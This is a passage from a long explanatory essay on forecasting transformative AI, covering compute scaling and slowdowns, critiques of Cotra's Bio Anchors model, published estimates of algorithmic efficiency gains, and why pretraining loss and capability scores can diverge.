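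Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center, two to three for a very large power plant and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. If investors wait to see the returns from one stage before paying for the next, the delays add up, and a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than in 2030, as the trend implies. The estimate is rough, and xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

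Spending in 2026 showed little sign of this slowdown. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An earlier Epoch AI study of scaling to 2030, summarized in its *2025 impact report* (2026), found that developers could probably overcome the limits on chips, power and data until then. Forecasters therefore have decent grounds to expect fast growth until about 2030, but very little evidence about growth after that.

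### A slowdown in 2030

Suppose effective compute grows by g1 orders of magnitude a year for T years and by a smaller amount, g2, from then on. A gap of D orders of magnitude that is too large to cross before the slowdown takes longer to cross by

delay = (D − g1 × T) × (1/g2 − 1/g1)

Smaller gaps are not delayed at all.

In one example, physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year from the start of 2027, so g1 is about 1.18. Spending on the largest run stops growing at the start of 2030, but chips still improve by 1.49x a year and algorithms by 3x, so g2 is 0.65. The table applies this scenario to an invented forecast whose gap is uncertain.

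| Percentile | Gap at the start of 2027 | Date without a slowdown | Date with a slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2 OOMs | late 2028 | late 2028 | none |
| 50th | 5 OOMs | early 2031 | early 2032 | 1.0 year |
| 90th | 8 OOMs | late 2033 | late 2036 | 3.1 years |

An extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the forecast date by ten months before the slowdown and by a year and a half after it. The slowdown therefore makes the forecast more sensitive to the size of the requirement, but only if the requirement is high.

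Cotra's cap on spending similarly cannot change her probability of TAI before about 2042, because at her growth rates spending on the largest run does not reach the cap of 1% of GDP until then.

### If algorithms slow down too

The example assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when spending stops growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. They forecast METR's task time horizon with two equations:

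Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of research, describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas.

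Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows steadily, A settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of E, which keeps that ratio constant. If developers also divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which in this model means that γ was constant as well. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

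The researchers tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with compute along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic plot, over about four orders of magnitude. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gave a time horizon nearly three times as long. The line flattened a little at the top, and the test covered only two families.

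To model the slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that spending would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterward and that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Compute would then follow its old trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly after that. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because 80% reliability is further away, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after 2028. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

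These long delays depend on the assumption that experimental compute alone limits algorithmic research. In the invented forecast above, the slowdown cuts the growth of physical compute by three quarters. If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, the median moves from 2032 to 2035 and the 90th percentile from 2036 to 2045.

The assumption also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried a version in which researchers' labor matters too. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

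That check covers only human staff. By their estimates, if compute growth starts at 5x a year, research labor would have to grow about eightfold a year to make up for the halving. No company can hire that quickly, but AI systems that do research might supply the labor, provided that labor can replace experiments as freely as the formula allows.

The historical data are not enough to determine which of these versions is right. Compute, staff and time horizons all grew over the same years, so steady growth in one could have been caused by either of the others. There is also some evidence that progress in capabilities can speed up without a matching change in compute. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without this ability had gained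 6 points a year. Epoch AI reports no comparable jump in the growth of training compute, although it has little data on the largest private models after early 2025.

### The Moore's law objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors is an elaborate way of restating the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander replies that steady progress in chips is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when TAI will arrive given those assumptions.

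The assumption that chips will keep getting cheaper matters more if transformative AI requires more compute. With Cotra's $1 billion training run in 2025, her growth rates and her cap on spending, and with algorithmic efficiency doubling every two and a half years, effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP in about 2046. If chips stop getting cheaper in 2025, it reaches that level in about 2066. For a requirement of 10^31 FLOP, near the median of her short-horizon anchor, the same change delays the date by only about four years.

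Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore a good one against the later half of the forecast, when spending has reached its cap and much of the remaining growth has to come from cheaper chips. The cost of chip factories is another reason to doubt that half. A commenter on the essay about Cotra's draft noted that the price of a leading factory doubles about every four years, and that on this trend, by about 2080, a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Another commenter replied that such factories also make far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly constant.

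Alexander thinks AGI will probably arrive before Moore's law breaks down, which would make the objection irrelevant. In recent years, only about a quarter of the growth in physical compute, measured in orders of magnitude, came from cheaper chips, and the rest came from higher spending. He accepts nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs. Nostalgebraist criticized Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress almost as an aside, but Alexander now considers that estimate the main reason her forecast date was too late.

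## How fast algorithms improve

In a passage quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra wrote that of the four main inputs to her forecast, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." She settled on a gain of roughly 1.3x a year, while most recent estimates for language models are between 2.5x and 10x.

### Cotra's starting point

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation it took to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They trained the networks on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that AlexNet had learned from. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half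 as many operations. The compute requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7x a year.

Small choices affect this figure. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. For later networks, changing how quickly the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) fell often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with little effect on final performance.

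The same paper has rougher figures for other tasks. The halving time was 17 months for a more demanding accuracy target in image recognition and four to six months for translation. It was four months for Go and 25 days for Dota 2, but each of those two figures covers a year or less of work by a single research group.

Cotra also used two sources from outside deep learning. One showed that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. The other was Katja Grace's 2013 survey of progress in six areas of computing, which Paul Christiano interpreted as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

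Cotra thought all these trends were probably too fast for transformative AI. They come from narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers can work on directly. Researchers can't work directly on a transformative model before one exists, so the compute needed to train one has to fall as a by-product of work on other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore chose longer halving times and capped the total gain after 2020, with different values for each anchor. The last column of the table shows when progress at the stated rate would reach the cap.

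| Anchor | Halving time | Gain per year | Limit on total gain | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.22x | 100x | 2043 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 1.26x | 100x | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.26x | 1,000x | 2050 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1.41x | 1,000x | 2040 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 1.41x | 10,000x | 2047 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.41x | 100,000x | 2053 |

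She allowed more room for improvement where the requirement was higher, so the anchors move closer together over time. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and 10 apart by 2100.

Cotra lengthened Hernandez and Brown's halving time, which they had already expected to be too long. Their method measures progress only after somebody has reached the target, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They thought that new capabilities like AlexNet's could represent efficiency gains of 100x or more.

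### Whether AlexNet was too easy a target

According to Alexander, Cotra erred because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements, while progress at the frontier of AI is faster. He cites later research in which the measured rate of progress varies roughly tenfold with the difficulty of the target.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months. The halving time was 6.7 months for 80% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84%, and three weeks for 88%. AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63%.

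Nearly all the variation in halving time comes from the last target, which was close to the best accuracy anyone had reached. The halving time falls by less than a third between 60% and 84% accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also found almost the same rate for their easier and harder image targets. Even near AlexNet's accuracy, the later study's halving time is about half theirs. Its overall estimate is nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

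The difficulty of the target is therefore only part of the explanation. The kind of task seems to matter more, since translation was already improving several times faster than image recognition in the figures available to Cotra.

### Estimating the rate for language models

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly in published models, so they estimate how much of the improvement more computation would explain and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that labor and capital do not account for.

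Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with the scaling law that Epoch AI also used in its Direct Approach, in which a model's error falls as its number of parameters N and its amount of training text D increase. They replaced both quantities with "effective" ones that grow over time:

effective N = N × e^(a × t)

effective D = D × e^(b × t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. A model from a later year then behaves like a larger model with more text, even if N and D are the same. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(a + b) each year.

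"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted an equation to data on how accurately 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection of news articles. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.4x). Of the roughly 90 versions of the equation tested, the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the range to between 1.5x and 64x a year.

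A basic weakness of the estimate is that developers introduced better algorithms in the same years as they trained larger models, so the data contain few cases of one without the other. The estimate also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while most recent progress in reasoning came from the training that follows.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around these problems. They combined 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, which makes it possible to compare old and new models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

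score = k × ln(training compute) + q

where k is the benefit of more compute and q is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, a developer can reach the same score with e^(Δq / k) times less compute.

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share the same algorithms. k averaged 0.168 across three families. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6x a year.

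Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it greatly changes the estimated rate of improvement. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20x. Across all the families, the estimates range from 1x to 50x a year. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 is different, and each family has only four models.

### The estimates as of late 2026

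Anson Ho, who led both studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that algorithms improve 10x a year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He says this guess might change from day to day. It is higher than most published figures partly because of gains from the later stages of training. Early reasoning models, for example, needed roughly a tenth as much compute as other models to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests.

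*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four published estimates of how fast algorithms improve and got 2.5x a year. It gave half the weight to an estimate of how quickly models become cheaper to run, because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed number of chips could support. That estimate, about 3x a year, comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which took the falling prices of openly available models and divided out the improvement in hardware.

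Tadepalli's pool also includes a figure of only 1.1x a year, which leaves out every improvement whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain in its experiments to such improvements.

| Source | Year | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2020 | Training a network to match AlexNet | 1.7x | not given |
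| Ho and colleagues | 2024 | Training a model to predict text equally well | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.4x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2025 | Running a model with the same test score | 3x | 1.5x to 6.8x |
| Ho and colleagues | 2025 | Training a model to the same score on many benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | All training, including the later stages | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Tadepalli | 2026 | A weighted mix of training and running | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |

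Several central estimates are close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of six to eight months and calls them independent: the 2024 regression, the study of prices, and a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regression is about training and the prices are about running a finished model. For instance, a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and be cheaper to run, without being cheaper to train.

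None of these estimates captures a recent sharp change in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' error at predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### When better algorithms go with larger runs

The 2024 regression assumes that all developers had equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains that developers choose the size of a run after seeing how well their algorithms work in smaller experiments. Run size may therefore be related to algorithm quality, which can distort the regression's result.

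Suppose the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression has no measure of the quality of each developer's algorithms, so it attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates how useful data are and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best algorithms use less data than their competitors, the regression overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

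A well-run company might have both the best algorithms and the best system for collecting data. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead might see no reason to pay for a larger training run.

Whitfill tested the size of the effect with a simulation that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study but invented results for the models, with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the unmeasured quality of the algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These are continuous growth rates, so the true gain was about 1.6x a year and the two estimates were 1.2x and 2.5x. If physical compute grows 5x a year and the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, the two estimates give forecast dates almost five years apart.

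The more developers' algorithms differ, the larger the distortion. Whitfill assumed how much they differ, but nobody has measured it. Other evidence hints that the regression overstates progress. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed find that a model's error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression found a power of about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the regression overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold on a log scale. Its estimate of 2.7x a year would become 1.1x, slower than any of Cotra's assumptions.

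Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the note's own mathematics gives a reason to doubt it. In the simplified model,

estimated power = true power × (1 + s)

where s is the percentage by which algorithmic quality changes, among developers in the same year, when the amount of data rises by 1%. Turning 0.37 into 0.04 requires an s of about −0.9. A developer with ten times as much data as a competitor would need to have algorithms nearly eight times less efficient. That is hard to believe of an industry in which the richest companies also employ many of the best researchers. Ho and colleagues had attributed the low figure to the scale of the models in their dataset.

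The 2025 benchmark study avoids part of the problem because it measures the benefit of compute within families of models that share algorithms. Its estimate is higher than 2.7x, although it also covers newer models and some later training. A direct comparison in Epoch AI's review is also evidence against a rate as low as 1.1x. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

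### Better data or better models

If training efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs, and suspects that better training data account for much of the improvement.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest text collection contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is far larger, and a trained classifier filtered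 it for usefulness.

Patel and Han tested models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because models trained on different text cannot be compared by how well they predict their own training data. They repeated runs with different random starting points to reduce noise. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and six years of better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, and adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

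If the gains multiply, the total is 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. Better data contribute 1.5x a year and better models 1.24x. The gain from models alone is close to Cotra's assumption, which helps explain why her starting figure was so low. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so their measurement could not include gains from better data. The language-model regressions do include them, because each developer chose its own training text.

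However, the experiment's largest runs used more than seven orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering can even hurt large models by leaving so little text that they must be trained on it many times. Patel and Han also think the experiment understates the value of better models, whose main benefit has been to make very large runs possible. Many of the improvements keep training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, problems that are mild at 10^19 FLOP.

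Forecasts depend partly on whether the gains from data can continue. Developers can improve internet text only so much by filtering it, and the supply is limited. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data (text that AI models write for training other models), which the leading companies use widely. If synthetic data cannot provide further gains, the main source of progress in their experiment will run out, even if researchers keep finding better algorithms at the same rate.

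### Catching up and moving ahead

The fastest estimate is 60x a year, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each of many capability levels. This minimum fell by a weighted average of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, which means it halved every two months.

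Estimates of how fast algorithms improve can depend heavily on a few models. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would multiply to more than 200 million times.

Part of the fall also comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Such calculations normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought an estimate of 60x was too high, but that 3x was too low because studies of pretraining leave out distillation and later training.

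Distillation can help a company catch up with an existing model, but not train the first transformative model, because there is no better model to learn from. A forecast of the first such model therefore requires an estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach new levels of capability falls, but a fixed-performance measurement can begin only after someone has reached the level. Using 60x a year in the crossing formula would make the forecast far too early. AlexNet's performance was also a level that someone had already reached, although Hernandez and Brown avoided the distortion from distillation by training every network from scratch.

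### What the rate does to the date

Alexander gives total growth of 3.6x a year for Cotra and Davidson, the product of 1.3x from algorithms and about 2.8x from physical compute. At that rate, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years. Raising only the algorithmic gain to 3x a year cuts this to 13.1 years. The remaining difference between Crox's growth figure and theirs cuts another 1.4 years. Algorithms therefore account for about six-sevenths of the ten years between the two forecasts.

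The effect depends on how fast physical compute grows. The table shows how many years it takes to cross twelve orders of magnitude at constant rates.

| Growth in physical compute per year | Algorithms 1.3x | Algorithms 3x | Algorithms 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87x (Cotra's rate after 2025) | 31.1 years | 16.0 years | 9.4 years |
| 2.8x | 21.6 years | 13.1 years | 8.3 years |
| 5x (measured since 2020) | 14.8 years | 10.2 years | 7.1 years |

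Raising the annual algorithmic gain from 1.3x to 3x moves the date by 15 years when physical compute grows slowly, but by less than five when it grows 5x a year. The algorithmic rate therefore matters more to someone who expects spending on chips to level off. Even with physical compute growing 5x a year, Anson Ho's range of 2x to 50x for the algorithmic gain gives crossing times of 5 to 12 years.

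A higher rate also lowers the estimate of the remaining gap. Six years of gains at 1.3x a year make training about 5 times more efficient, compared with about 700 times at 3x a year. Two forecasters who agree on the 2020 requirement and on today's physical compute can therefore differ by a factor of more than 100 in their estimates of the remaining gap, even if they expect the same progress from now on.

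These calculations ignore Cotra's limits on the total gain from algorithms, which can cancel the effect of a higher rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms can contribute at most three of the twelve orders of magnitude. Physical compute has to supply the other nine, which takes about 20 years at 2.8x a year. With Cotra's halving time of two years, algorithms also take about 20 years to reach their limit. If they improve 3x a year instead, they reach it in a little over six years, but physical compute still takes about 20, so the date doesn't change.

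Anyone who corrects Cotra's rate also has to decide whether to keep her limit. At 3x a year from 2020, the medium-horizon anchor would have reached its 1,000x limit during 2026. Unlike the recent rate, the limit is untested, because no one has measured how much more efficient training can become. With physical compute growing 2.8x a year, correcting the rate, which is the best-known error in the original, brings the date forward by about seven years if the limit is removed but hardly changes it if the limit is kept.

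## Whether hardware and algorithms can be multiplied into one number

The crossing times so far all multiply growth in physical compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. This assumes that a better algorithm saves the same fraction of the computation in small and large runs. It also assumes that saving computation is as good as adding it, so that a developer who makes training ten times more efficient ends up with the same model as one who buys ten times as many chips. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 goes against both assumptions.

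### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Suppose an old model took C FLOP to train, and a new algorithm lets a developer match it with only C / f(C) FLOP. Effective compute treats f as a constant, such as 3. If f rises with C, no single number describes the algorithm's efficiency gain, because the gain grows as developers train larger models.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team mostly from MIT looked for gains of this kind by training small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. They also changed the Transformer's components one at a time, and most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted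 total of 21.7x, but a model with all the changes gained only 7.9x, so improvements overlap even at a single scale.

The team then trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law,

L − E = a × C^(−α)

where L is the model's error, E is the part of it that no model can remove, and a is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times more compute (10^(0.093/0.067)) to improve as much as a Transformer does with ten times more. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Removing four later improvements from the Transformer hardly changed its exponent, which suggests that those gains are about the same at every scale.

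Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of a large run in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360x since 2012. This is the product of three gains: 352x from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, 3.7x from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and 2.6x from changes that help equally at every scale. The gain from the better rule also grows in very large runs. Together, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

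Transformers beat LSTMs in small runs too, so less than 88% of the progress would have disappeared if runs had stayed small. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 20x, or 1.3x a year, which matches Cotra's assumption. The 3,360x gain works out to 2.1x a year over the same period.

The experiments measured the difference between the two exponents well, but the 88% figure depends on extrapolating that difference across roughly five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference by a quarter moves the total gain from 3,360x to between 485x and 35,860x, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. Researchers have also put far less effort into training large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

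### Two growth rates from one history

If developers stopped inventing and only trained larger versions of one design every year, and that design was twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every scale, algorithms would show no improvement compared with the ordinary Transformer. They would still improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, according to the same paper, because each larger run would increase the design's advantage over the LSTM.

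Either comparison can give the right date if the forecaster uses it throughout. Bio Anchors states its requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, when the leading language models were already Transformers. In the paper's example, physical compute grows 4.1x a year, which would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 19.6 years. Including the 63% cuts this to 14.5 years, which is five years too early because the gap is measured in Transformer computation but the growth is measured in LSTM computation. If the forecaster also restated the requirement in LSTM computation, the gap would widen by about the same proportion as the growth rate, and the forecast would return to about 19.6 years.

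In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives another example with invented numbers. He supposes that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that discovers it and then scales up its runs will eventually record a fourfold gain, but would have gained only 10% if it had kept its runs small.

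He wants to know whether AI could keep improving algorithms very quickly with a fixed amount of hardware. The 4x is misleading for that question because most of it came from the extra hardware. But he thinks the distortion is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much between measurements.

To show the size of the effect, he invents a company that trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it could use the new algorithms to train a model on 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the old ones would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the gain with hardware held fixed is 2.5x. At 2.5x a year, better algorithms alone would take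 about ten years to cover four orders of magnitude, compared with under eight at 3.3x.

Davidson's argument is reasonable for a company's measurements of its own recent work, though he is guessing how companies make them. It doesn't apply to the long historical studies behind most published rates. For example, the regression that produced the estimate of 2.7x a year covers 2012 to 2023, when the compute of notable models grew by nearly seven orders of magnitude.

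A rate of algorithmic progress that includes gains from scale is the right one to extend if hardware keeps growing as it did in the years a study covers, but it is too high if hardware slows. In the invented forecast above with a slowdown in 2030, physical compute grows 5x a year before the slowdown and 1.49x a year after it, while algorithms continue to improve 3x a year. Suppose half of that algorithmic gain, on a logarithmic scale, depends on runs getting larger and slows in the same proportion as physical compute. The median then moves from early 2032 to early 2033, and the 90th percentile from late 2036 to mid-2039. The delay could be longer, because developers who can't afford larger runs may also fail to notice algorithms that only help at large scale.

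### Ability that does not show up in the loss

The scaling laws in these studies measure how well a model predicts text. Its average error, called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A log-perplexity of 0.90 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 41%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

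After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a working program. This can make the model much more capable without changing the base model's loss.

The clearest example is a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to loss figures that OpenAI had just published. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) describes the two models as having roughly equal losses but very different capability scores, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's numbers as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The capability score is a variant of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

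| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the strongest counterexample to a single measure of effective compute. It predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the capability index. If effective compute determined both results, the model with more of it would do at least as well as the other on both. A forecaster can still define effective compute by loss or by benchmark scores, but the two definitions rank these models in opposite order.

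Kaplan found a similar but smaller effect in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

This is a particular problem for the Direct Approach. If reinforcement learning can produce a good researcher from a model whose predictions are still easy to tell from human text, the approach's compute requirement is too high, perhaps by more than Epoch AI's adjustment for shortcuts allows. A requirement based on a target loss also shouldn't be combined with a growth rate that includes gains from reinforcement learning, because those gains don't bring the model closer to that loss.

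Progress on pretraining loss and on capability can also speed up at different times. Epoch AI finds that progress on three of its four measures of capability accelerated around when the first reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling very slowly. The exception was a coding test that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments that began in 2024, notes that the acceleration in the capability index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's accelerated by a similar amount only in late 2025. On this reading, each company roughly doubled its pace once, perhaps when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Someone who looked only at the best model on each date could mistake this for repeated acceleration across the whole industry.

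### The break in OpenAI's loss record

Kaplan was responding to figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress, partly so that they can agree on safety limits. He reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

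GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that log-perplexity then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better, but it was a larger model. Log-perplexity began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, and a model at about 0.76 started producing major results in mathematics.

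Ajeya Cotra (now at METR), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Under a steady scaling law, if effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant fraction, so the yearly fall should instead get smaller. Something therefore changed at OpenAI in 2026, which could have been larger training runs, better algorithms, better data, help from AI in research, or a combination of these. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from the other explanations.

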